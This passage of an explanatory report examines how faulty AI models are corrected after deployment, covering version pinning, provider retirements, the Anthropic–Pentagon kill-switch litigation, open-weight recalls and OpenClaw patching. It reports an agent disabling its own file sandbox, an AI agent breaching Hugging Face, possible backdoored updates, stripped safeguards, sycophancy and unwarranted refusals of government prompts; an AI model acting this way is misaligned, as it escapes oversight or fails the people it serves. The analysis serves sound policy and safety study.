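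How quickly those customers applied the fix depended on their own maintenance schedules. Publishing the details of a flaw is also riskier while some customers still have to patch, because attackers can read the details too. AppOmni waited until January 2026 to publish, which gave the slower customers more than two months to patch.

### Why customers pin a version

Cloud platforms usually offer a model under two kinds of name. One points to the newest version, so a customer who uses it gets changes automatically. The other includes a date or version number and keeps pointing to the same weights, and a customer who uses it has pinned the version.

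Customers pin a version because a new model that is better on average can be worse at their particular task. Suppose an insurer's agent reads claim letters and enters the details in a database. A new version might write dates in a different format, or ask a question where the old one made a sensible guess, and the program that uses its output might then fail. The insurer can guard against this with regression testing, which means running each new version on old cases with known answers and checking whether any results are worse.

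Several platforms sell tools for such tests. According to Ansari, Amazon lets customers score a model automatically or with human reviewers, and Google can build evaluations from a customer's production logs. But OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down a month later, so customers who relied on it had to move their tests as well as their models.

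Besides running old cases, a careful customer tests a new version in stages. One sequence that Ansari describes starts with validation and a sandbox trial. The new version then "shadows" the old one, so both process real requests but only the old version's answers are used. If the results pass a set threshold, the customer switches over and keeps the old version ready for a rollback. Shadowing is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because the customer can't let both versions send the same payment.

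Customers in regulated industries may have to test a new model before they adopt it. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US banking supervisors told banks to validate their models, and to validate them again after material changes. A bank that follows such a process may need a validation report and a committee's approval before it accepts a new model, even one released only to fix a dangerous fault.

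The provider can still change its filters and the software that serves the model after a customer pins a version. A pin would therefore not protect a customer against infrastructure bugs like the three that degraded Claude in August 2025. But the provider can also add a new filter to protect pinned customers while they test a new model.

### What pinning costs in correction time

Once a corrected version is available, a pinned customer keeps using the faulty one until it has finished testing and approving the replacement, or until the provider retires the old version. Adoption therefore takes

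$$t_{\text{adopt}} = \min(t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{approve}},\; R)$$

where $R$ is the time left before retirement. If the provider has set no retirement date, $R$ has no limit.

The effect on exposure can be large. Suppose 40% of accounts have pinned a faulty version, all the others get the fix at once, and the pinned accounts move at a steady rate over a notice period of $L$ days. Then

$$E = N \times 0.4 \times \frac{L}{2}$$

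Averaged over all accounts, this comes to 12 days with 60 days' notice and 36 days with 180 days' notice, compared with about four days for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

This somewhat overstates the case against pinning, because the newest version is sometimes the faulty one, and customers who pinned the previous version then avoid the fault. Pinning protects customers from faults that an update introduces but leaves them with faults that an update removes, and they can't know which will come next when they decide whether to pin.

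### Retirement schedules and the last day

Providers don't want to run old models indefinitely, so they publish retirement dates. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft also gave 60 days' notice on Azure, or 30 for preview models. Amazon promised six months' notice on Bedrock and said it would offer each model for at least a year after launch. Google scheduled stable Gemini versions for retirement no earlier than a year after their release. OpenAI's notice periods varied by model. Developers using the GPT-4.5 preview had three months to switch to another model, and those using a long-context version of GPT-4 had a year.

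OpenAI announces retirements by email and on a public page, and Amazon and Google follow their general procedures for retiring cloud services, according to Ansari. On most platforms, requests to a retired version return an error. If a customer has missed or ignored the notices, its agent will then stop working until someone switches it to another model.

Azure lets customers choose in advance whether a deployment upgrades as soon as Microsoft makes a new version the default, upgrades only when its current version expires, or never upgrades automatically. With the last option, the deployment stops working when its version expires. An automatic upgrade avoids that outage, but the customer may never have tested the new version. Upgrading is probably the better choice for an agent that drafts meeting notes, while an outage may be safer for one that approves payments.

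Such notice periods suit routine replacement, but a provider facing a dangerous fault doesn't have to wait for them. A pin protects the customer against unwanted changes but not against withdrawal. In June 2026 Amazon revoked access to Fable 5 within hours of the US government's order.

### Throttling and suspending customers

Ansari describes a provider's off-switch as a series of steps. The provider can slow a customer's access, suspend the customer or one of its workspaces, retire a model version or, in a catastrophe, close the platform. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, provides for throttling, then suspension, then termination.

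Throttling is easy because platforms already limit traffic for billing and capacity reasons. Ansari reports that Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those in its fourth tier 4,000, so moving a customer from the fourth tier to the first would cut its maximum traffic by a factor of 80. The remaining requests would still reach the faulty model, though, and an agent needs only one to do something harmful. Throttling is most useful for limiting damage while people work out whether an alarm is real.

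Suspending one workspace is more selective than suspending a whole company, but the provider has to know which workspace has the problem. Privacy terms can make that difficult. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have it retain no data. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to ask for this, but it leaves the provider with less evidence when something goes wrong, and the provider may have to rely on the customer to notice.

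Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including access control, rate limits and the off-switch, rest on technology already in commercial use. That rating applies when the deployer cooperates. Against an uncooperative deployer with a state's resources, Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty inadequate and none adequate. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. They also apply to models that commercial providers serve. If a customer runs its own copy on an isolated network, its requests never pass through the provider's rate limit.

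### How a new Claude reaches a classified network

The best-documented isolated deployment is Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, because a lawsuit produced sworn evidence about how it works. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. One partner, the defence contractor Palantir, hosts Claude inside secure military networks.

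In practice, this Claude has been a limited agent. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot. It summarised intelligence and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Updates to a more autonomous agent on the same network would presumably have to follow the same route.

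The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that route. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor and has no further role in the deployment. It can't see prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down the running model. Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The usage policy is only a contract term. Anthropic can't enforce it technically on these networks or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model.

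A repair would therefore have to begin with the Pentagon or a contractor noticing a fault and telling Anthropic. Anthropic can't patch the installed model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. Third-party cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it doesn't run or supervise these tests. The new model goes into operation only after the Pentagon's side has approved it.

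Installing a replacement model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that the swap is simple. Security reviews and approvals take much longer. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Staff also have to rebuild the connections between the model and other software.

The Pentagon can probably stop using a faulty Claude much faster than it can get a corrected one. It could also change the parts it controls, such as the model's instructions or the data it can reach, but changing the weights on its own would be harder. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses the intellectual property rights the Pentagon needs from contractors to modify and upgrade their AI systems.

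### The dispute over a kill switch

The lawsuit grew out of a disagreement about permitted uses of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its products from certain military systems.

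The government's main justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, testified that Claude ran on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he said there was no remote access or kill switch, and that Anthropic could not push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. The company repeated this in April in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington. Newsday reported that Anthropic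 said it can't manipulate Claude on classified networks, and Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company also said the Pentagon can test each model before deployment.

The government then changed its argument. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about a remote shutdown and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access to the deployed model was not its "true concern". Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access".

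Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his testimony alone would deserve some caution. But the government, which runs the networks and had strong reason to contradict him, offered no evidence of a back door. For this deployment, the absence of a kill switch is therefore about as well established as an outsider could hope for. This finding doesn't apply to the models that Anthropic hosts, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

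The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because a developer decides how it trains each new version and the customer's tests sample only some of the model's behaviour. A saboteur could tie a hidden behaviour to a phrase that nobody would think to test. Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and that the government had given no reason to expect it of Anthropic. She added that the government had not explained in its record why the Pentagon's own testing would be inadequate.

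A model can also refuse requests without any sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Such refusals come from a model's training or its filters, so they can happen even on an isolated network. For a military user, an unexpected refusal could be nearly as disruptive as a remote shutdown.

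### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that open disagreement over contract terms was not such a risk. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

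The D.C. Circuit appeals court reviewed the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the designation. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was less interested in a kill switch than in whether the Pentagon could rely on the model. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

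On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading turns ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson argued similarly in dissent that the law required intentional subversion by deceptive means.

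On the kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

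The remark about amber is right about how customers depend on developers. The Pentagon can refuse any update, but a customer that refuses them all keeps every known fault and falls steadily behind. Over a few years, the developer's influence through new versions may matter more than a kill switch would. But that influence is slow and works only if the customer accepts the new version, so it gives little reason to fear a shutdown in the middle of an operation or to expect that Anthropic could fix an urgent fault.

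The two rulings are compatible because they apply different definitions. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force for now.

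### Removing a model from an isolated network

The designation also led the Pentagon to order what amounts to a recall by the customer. In early March its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors. By contrast, Anthropic had cut off hosted users of Fable 5 in less than five hours. The Pentagon's removal was slower mostly because it wanted to keep working during the change. Its staff could have switched off any single copy in minutes, but they first had to find the copies, including those inside contractors' products, and disconnect each from the software around it.

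Replacing a model also carries risk. Staff who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check twice. Kahn told Scientific American she worried that people would trust the new model too readily at first, because they would still be looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A customer that removes a faulty model in a hurry should therefore expect its staff to catch fewer errors for a while.

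## Open model weights after release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a set of files that work offline. The developer usually doesn't know the copy exists, and a fault found after release stays in that copy until the person running it decides to act.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A program runs a model by loading its weights into memory and using them to calculate an output, which requires no contact with the developer. A developer could publish the weights with software that checks for recalls each time it starts, but users could load the same weights in a program that doesn't check. Users could avoid filters the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

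OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, but nobody could reverse the company's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

Download counts don't show how many copies are in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that outdated software keeps automatically downloading pre-2023 models that nobody is really using. But a single download can also supply a whole company. Nobody can therefore measure the number of active copies or the residual share, so a developer that publishes a fix can't tell how far it has spread.

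Many people also run a modified version instead of the original. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight with less precision, so that it fits on a laptop. Merging combines the weights of several models. These methods all start from the original weights, so a fault in the original usually survives, though further training sometimes weakens it. The modified version gets a new name, and its users may not know what it came from.

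Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family relationships across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), more than 5% of language models were at least five steps away from the original model. A model's derivatives usually had more downloads in total than the model itself. A developer that corrects only its own version may therefore miss most of the users.

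Many of those users get their models from people who only repackage them. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that converts other developers' models for use on personal computers, had the most downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Its share was 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came second.

Tracing a fault through a model family is difficult because uploaders don't always name the model theirs was derived from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for inferring which model descends from which, but it assumes that no model in the family is missing. Some models have disappeared from Hugging Face for legal or commercial reasons, leaving gaps in the family trees. Deleting a faulty model can therefore make its descendants harder to find, unless the platform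 keeps a record of what it deleted.

### What the developer can still do

The developer can delete the official repository from which people download the model. New users then have to find another source, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Existing users may not notice unless their software tries to download the model again.

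The benefit depends heavily on timing. Suppose $N$ copies are in use when the developer deletes the repository, $d$ people a day would otherwise have downloaded the model, and a fraction $m$ of them find it elsewhere. If nobody stops using their copy, the exposure over the next $H$ days is

$$E = NH + \frac{m\,d\,H^2}{2}$$

Deleting the repository reduces only the second term. With a million copies in use and 10,000 new ones a day, exposure over 100 days is 150 million copy-days if the developer does nothing. If the developer deletes the repository but half of the new users find a mirror, meaning a copy on another account or site, the figure falls to 125 million. If none of them do, it is still 100 million. In the first hours after a release $N$ is small, so deletion could prevent nearly all the exposure, but only if nobody has put up a mirror yet.

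Changing the licence does less, because a stricter licence applies only to people who get the model from the developer later. Those who already have it under a permissive licence such as MIT, which allows copying, modification and redistribution, can generally continue on the old terms. Licence terms also change as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative had a different licence from its parent in 15% of 320,065 cases. Most of these changes loosened the terms, sometimes in breach of the parent's licence. A new licence may still influence a large company with a legal department, but it won't stop anyone who wants to use the model for a crime.

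A public warning on a model's download page is easy to post, and people about to download the model will probably see it. Existing users have no particular reason to visit the page again. Warnings also tend to be missing from derivative models. On Hugging Face, a model's risks and limits usually appear in its model card, a document on the download page. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that suggested a program had generated them.

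Of these measures, only releasing a better version gives existing users a replacement for the faulty model. But they have to choose to install it, and the makers of derivatives have to redo their own work on the new version. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. Updates to the software around the model can spread more easily. A better version also does nothing about users who want the fault, such as a fraudster who keeps the original model because the new one refuses to help with fraud.

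### What past withdrawals achieved

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model based on Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours. The next day the team apologised in a post quoted by Android Authority, saying it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or otherwise harmful output.

By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also just added WizardLM 2 to its service. Microsoft had acted about as quickly as anyone could expect, but too late to stop the model from spreading. It withdrew the model because of a missing test, not a known fault, so the case is better evidence of how fast copies spread than of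 how much harm they do.

The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much slower. Runway created this image generator with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train the model, included child sexual abuse material. They urged developers to deprecate models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. LAION released a cleaned-up index the following August, but this had no effect on models already trained on the old one. Stanford researcher David Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

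Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository that same week, describing this as a planned deprecation of models it had not been actively maintaining. Just over a week later, another account had a copy online, and by November 2025 its Hugging Face listing showed 2.36 million downloads. Longpre and colleagues found two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. Together they accounted for 3.5% of downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1, the most popular single model.

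The deletion was a minor inconvenience for new users. When a user called aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum of getting an error page instead of the model, someone replied with the address of a repository that had the same content. Another mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026.

A more recent withdrawal involved VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between realistic voices. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, the company announced on the project page *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the code because people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. A group called vibevoice-community (2025) had made a backup the day before, which the MIT licence allowed. The group then added unofficial code for fine-tuning the model, which let people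 do more with VibeVoice than they could before the withdrawal.

In December Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model that can't clone voices, and the community's page offers it alongside the older models that can. A copy of the largest withdrawn model, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice*, was online in August 2026. Its model card still includes Microsoft's promise to update the repository if anyone reports undesired behaviour, although the repository now belongs to someone else. The copy had only three downloads in the previous month, so a mirror's existence doesn't mean many people use it.

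Hosting platforms can delete copies that the developer can't, but users can upload them to another platform. After Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Platforms can also remove models inconsistently. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down one modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models remained available, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

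A platform might achieve more by focusing on the accounts that repackage models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, so deleting the first upload would leave most of the copies online. But three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Closing such accounts could reduce the supply considerably, at least until others take over, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

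### Safeguards that have to come before release

A developer can't rely on fixing the weights after release, so it has to find and prevent faults beforehand. One way is a staged release, in which people first use the model on the developer's servers or in a small group. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses, correct the model and decide whether to publish the weights at all. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably show up at this stage.

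A hosted trial reveals less about what people will do once they can change the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing the worst case, in which someone fine-tunes the model to cause harm. If the developer's specialists can make the model dangerous this way, the developer should assume that others will too. Neither test helps with a fault that people discover a year after release.

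Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this using fairly harmless biology facts as a reasonable proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They made a blocklist of technical terms and checked every training document against it. A strict filter discarded all documents with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the smaller set and discarded only 4.96% of that set. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

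The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing biology, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, another method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Ordinary users fine-tune models all the time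 and could remove a safeguard this way without meaning to.

The main weakness of filtering for an agent is that the model can still use dangerous information it finds with a search tool. In the study, filtered models answered biology questions well when given the relevant text. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. It would probably do little to stop an agent from flattering its user or obeying instructions hidden in an email. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, since someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to obtain. The dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

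Evidence on filtering from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering reduced knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and one in which it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They find it hard to say why, because developers publish little about what they filtered and how. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less durable. Stokel-Walker reported that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them difficult enough.

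Even a partial safeguard is worth having because it reduces the harm that people with little skill or money can do with a copy, but it can't replace the ability to fix a model later. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable, so it also calls for society to become more resilient to their risks. It considers this resilience a shared interest of all countries, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

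### The case for open weights

People who have the weights can repair a model without waiting for its developer. If an agent keeps misreading the names of medicines, a hospital can fine-tune the model on corrected examples and share the result with other hospitals. Outsiders can also look for faults that the developer missed. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 over the missing toxicity test, OctoAI was able to publish its own toxicity results because it still had the weights.

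Most users don't have the skills or computing power for such repairs, but they can install a version that someone else has fixed. They have good reason to do so if the fault harms them, for example by making an agent delete the wrong files, but much less reason if it harms other people. A person who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the version without the repair. This person can also remove the model's safeguards, using the same freedom to modify it that lets a hospital improve it.

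Defenders of open weights also point out that removing one model achieves little if others are just as capable. This is often true of older models, but the argument is less convincing when a developer is about to release a model with a capability no other open model has, because nobody can undo the release if it turns out to be a mistake.

Open weights also protect users from losing a model they depend on. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have affected customers who had their own copy of its weights. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against US restrictions on open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days of publication but Anthropic did not. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had made the same argument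 in June. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it sells the chips people need to run them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Security teams have a particular reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw during an emergency. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack with help from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*.

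Scientists need old models to check published results. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated, and 34.3% on at least one that no longer worked. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service.

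Researchers can in principle repeat an experiment on an open-weight model for as long as someone keeps the files. This includes experiments on faulty models, so a recall that destroyed every copy would also destroy the evidence needed to study the fault. Researchers usually can't rebuild the model, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data.

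## Agent software on users' own machines

Nobody can recall model weights from a user's laptop, but the harness around them is ordinary software that its developer can fix by publishing a new version. Some users run an open-weight model on the same machine as the harness, while others connect the harness to a hosted model such as Claude. In both cases, flaws in the harness remain after the model is fixed.

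In 2026 researchers found that an agent running in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source tool for coding agents, could switch off the protection that kept it from writing outside its own folder. DeepSeek fixed the tool on 27 August, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026). The fix didn't require changing any model's weights, but every user had to install a new version of the tool.

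The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Its users message it through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read their files and use their accounts. A program called the gateway runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server and connects the model to these services. Users manage it through a control panel in a web browser.

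### From advisory to restart

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company depthfirst found a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let an attacker take control of an OpenClaw agent and everything it could access. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, and the first public description appeared on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). Detecting the flaw, deciding what to do and building a fix therefore took days at most, and users could download the fix before the flaw became public.

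The rest of the correction time depended on users. A new version reaches npm, the public package registry, within minutes, but users have to hear about it and install it. Advisories such as runZero's urged people to update quickly, though presumably few people outside security teams read them. The gateway also logs a notice about new versions when it starts, according to OpenClaw's *Updating*, but someone who talks to the agent on WhatsApp and leaves the gateway running for weeks may never see it. Employers could tell staff to update but may not know who has OpenClaw, because people often install it outside the company's usual software channels, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*.

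Users also have to keep installing updates. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. Few users could judge which of them mattered. According to IBM, OpenClaw fixed another serious flaw, ClawJacked, on 26 February. Anyone who updated in January and then stopped was again running software with a publicly known flaw within a month.

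Installing an OpenClaw release usually takes one command, which downloads the new version, runs some checks and restarts the gateway. But many people run OpenClaw in a container, a packaged environment that they have to replace as a whole. In a container, the command skips the update, displays an instruction to fetch a new container image and exits without an error, according to OpenClaw's reference page for the command. A nightly script that runs the command and checks only for errors would record a success each time. The command also doesn't work on machines where the user's account lacks permission to replace the files, or where the operating system's package manager has to replace them.

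The updater can also have bugs, and a new release can't fix the old updater that is supposed to install it. For example, the updater in version 2026.9.4 stops if it finds certain database errors, so users then have to install the corrected release by hand.

The last step is a restart. A running program keeps using the code it loaded when it started, so a user who replaces the files manually must restart the gateway before the fix takes effect.

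### What the February scan measured

On 9 February, eleven days after the fix, the security ratings company SecurityScorecard published the results of an internet-wide scan. It had found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels and judged 12,812 installations open to remote takeover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

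SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* explains the method. The researchers searched for web pages with OpenClaw's icon or title and for related names in public records. The title was a rough guide to a panel's age, because the project took the name OpenClaw on the day it released the fix. Of 23,505 active panels, 39.5% still had the title Clawdbot and 38.5% had Moltbot, a name the project used for a few days in January. At least 78% were therefore running a version from before the fix. If the share was that high throughout the eleven days, the average exposure per copy was at least

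$$\frac{E}{N} \ge 0.78 \times 11 \approx 8.6 \text{ days}$$

Many of these users had only just installed the agent. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, describes growth from about 1,000 exposed copies to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. Users who had installed the newest version may not have expected to need another within days.

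Scanners can find only copies that answer connections from the internet. SecurityScorecard found these heavily concentrated at major cloud and hosting providers, so many were probably on rented servers rather than people's own computers. A scan would not find a copy on a laptop that accepts connections only from the same machine, but the University of Toronto warned that such copies had the flaw too. The scan therefore missed an unknown number of vulnerable agents, whose owners may have updated faster or slower than people with servers.

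However, most of the exposed panels that Censys found still required a token, a kind of password. SecurityScorecard also said that OpenClaw accepts connections from anywhere by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), which compares the company's claims with OpenClaw's code, found this to be true of the standard container setup but not of a normal installation. The same analysis examined 59 vulnerability claims from outside reviews and found none exploitable in the current code. This reassurance doesn't extend to people running older versions, which may have been less strict, according to the analysis.

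### Reconciling the counts

News reports also said that 63% of the installations were vulnerable, which doesn't match the other numbers. The 12,812 vulnerable installations are 45% of the 28,663 addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* says SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations on those addresses, and 12,812 is 32% of that. The news reports don't explain what the 63% is a share of. The roughly 18,300 panels with old names would be 64% of the addresses, but this may be a coincidence. A later version of SecurityScorecard's report gave 15,200 vulnerable installations and 42,900 addresses, and its new figure of 35.4% is the first divided by the second.

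The count of 40,000 installations is higher than the count of 28,663 addresses because one address can have several installations. By 12 February the number of installations had passed 135,000, Constantinescu reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). SecurityScorecard was updating its data every 15 minutes while new users kept arriving. Its vice president Jeremy Turner said in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the first scan for a flaw usually finds the most exposure, but that here the number rose over time. Some owners may well have been patching, but new copies were appearing faster than old ones went offline.

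Counts from late March differ even more. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of over 500,000 internet-facing copies, while CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 live ones in Censys data from 31 March. CyberDesserts calculates that exposure had fallen by 53% since February, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with the Censys figure. Censys's own count roughly tripled between the end of January and the end of March. It had fallen to just over 54,000 in the company's October report, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026). That suggests a real decline of about 14% since March, though Censys may have changed its search terms.

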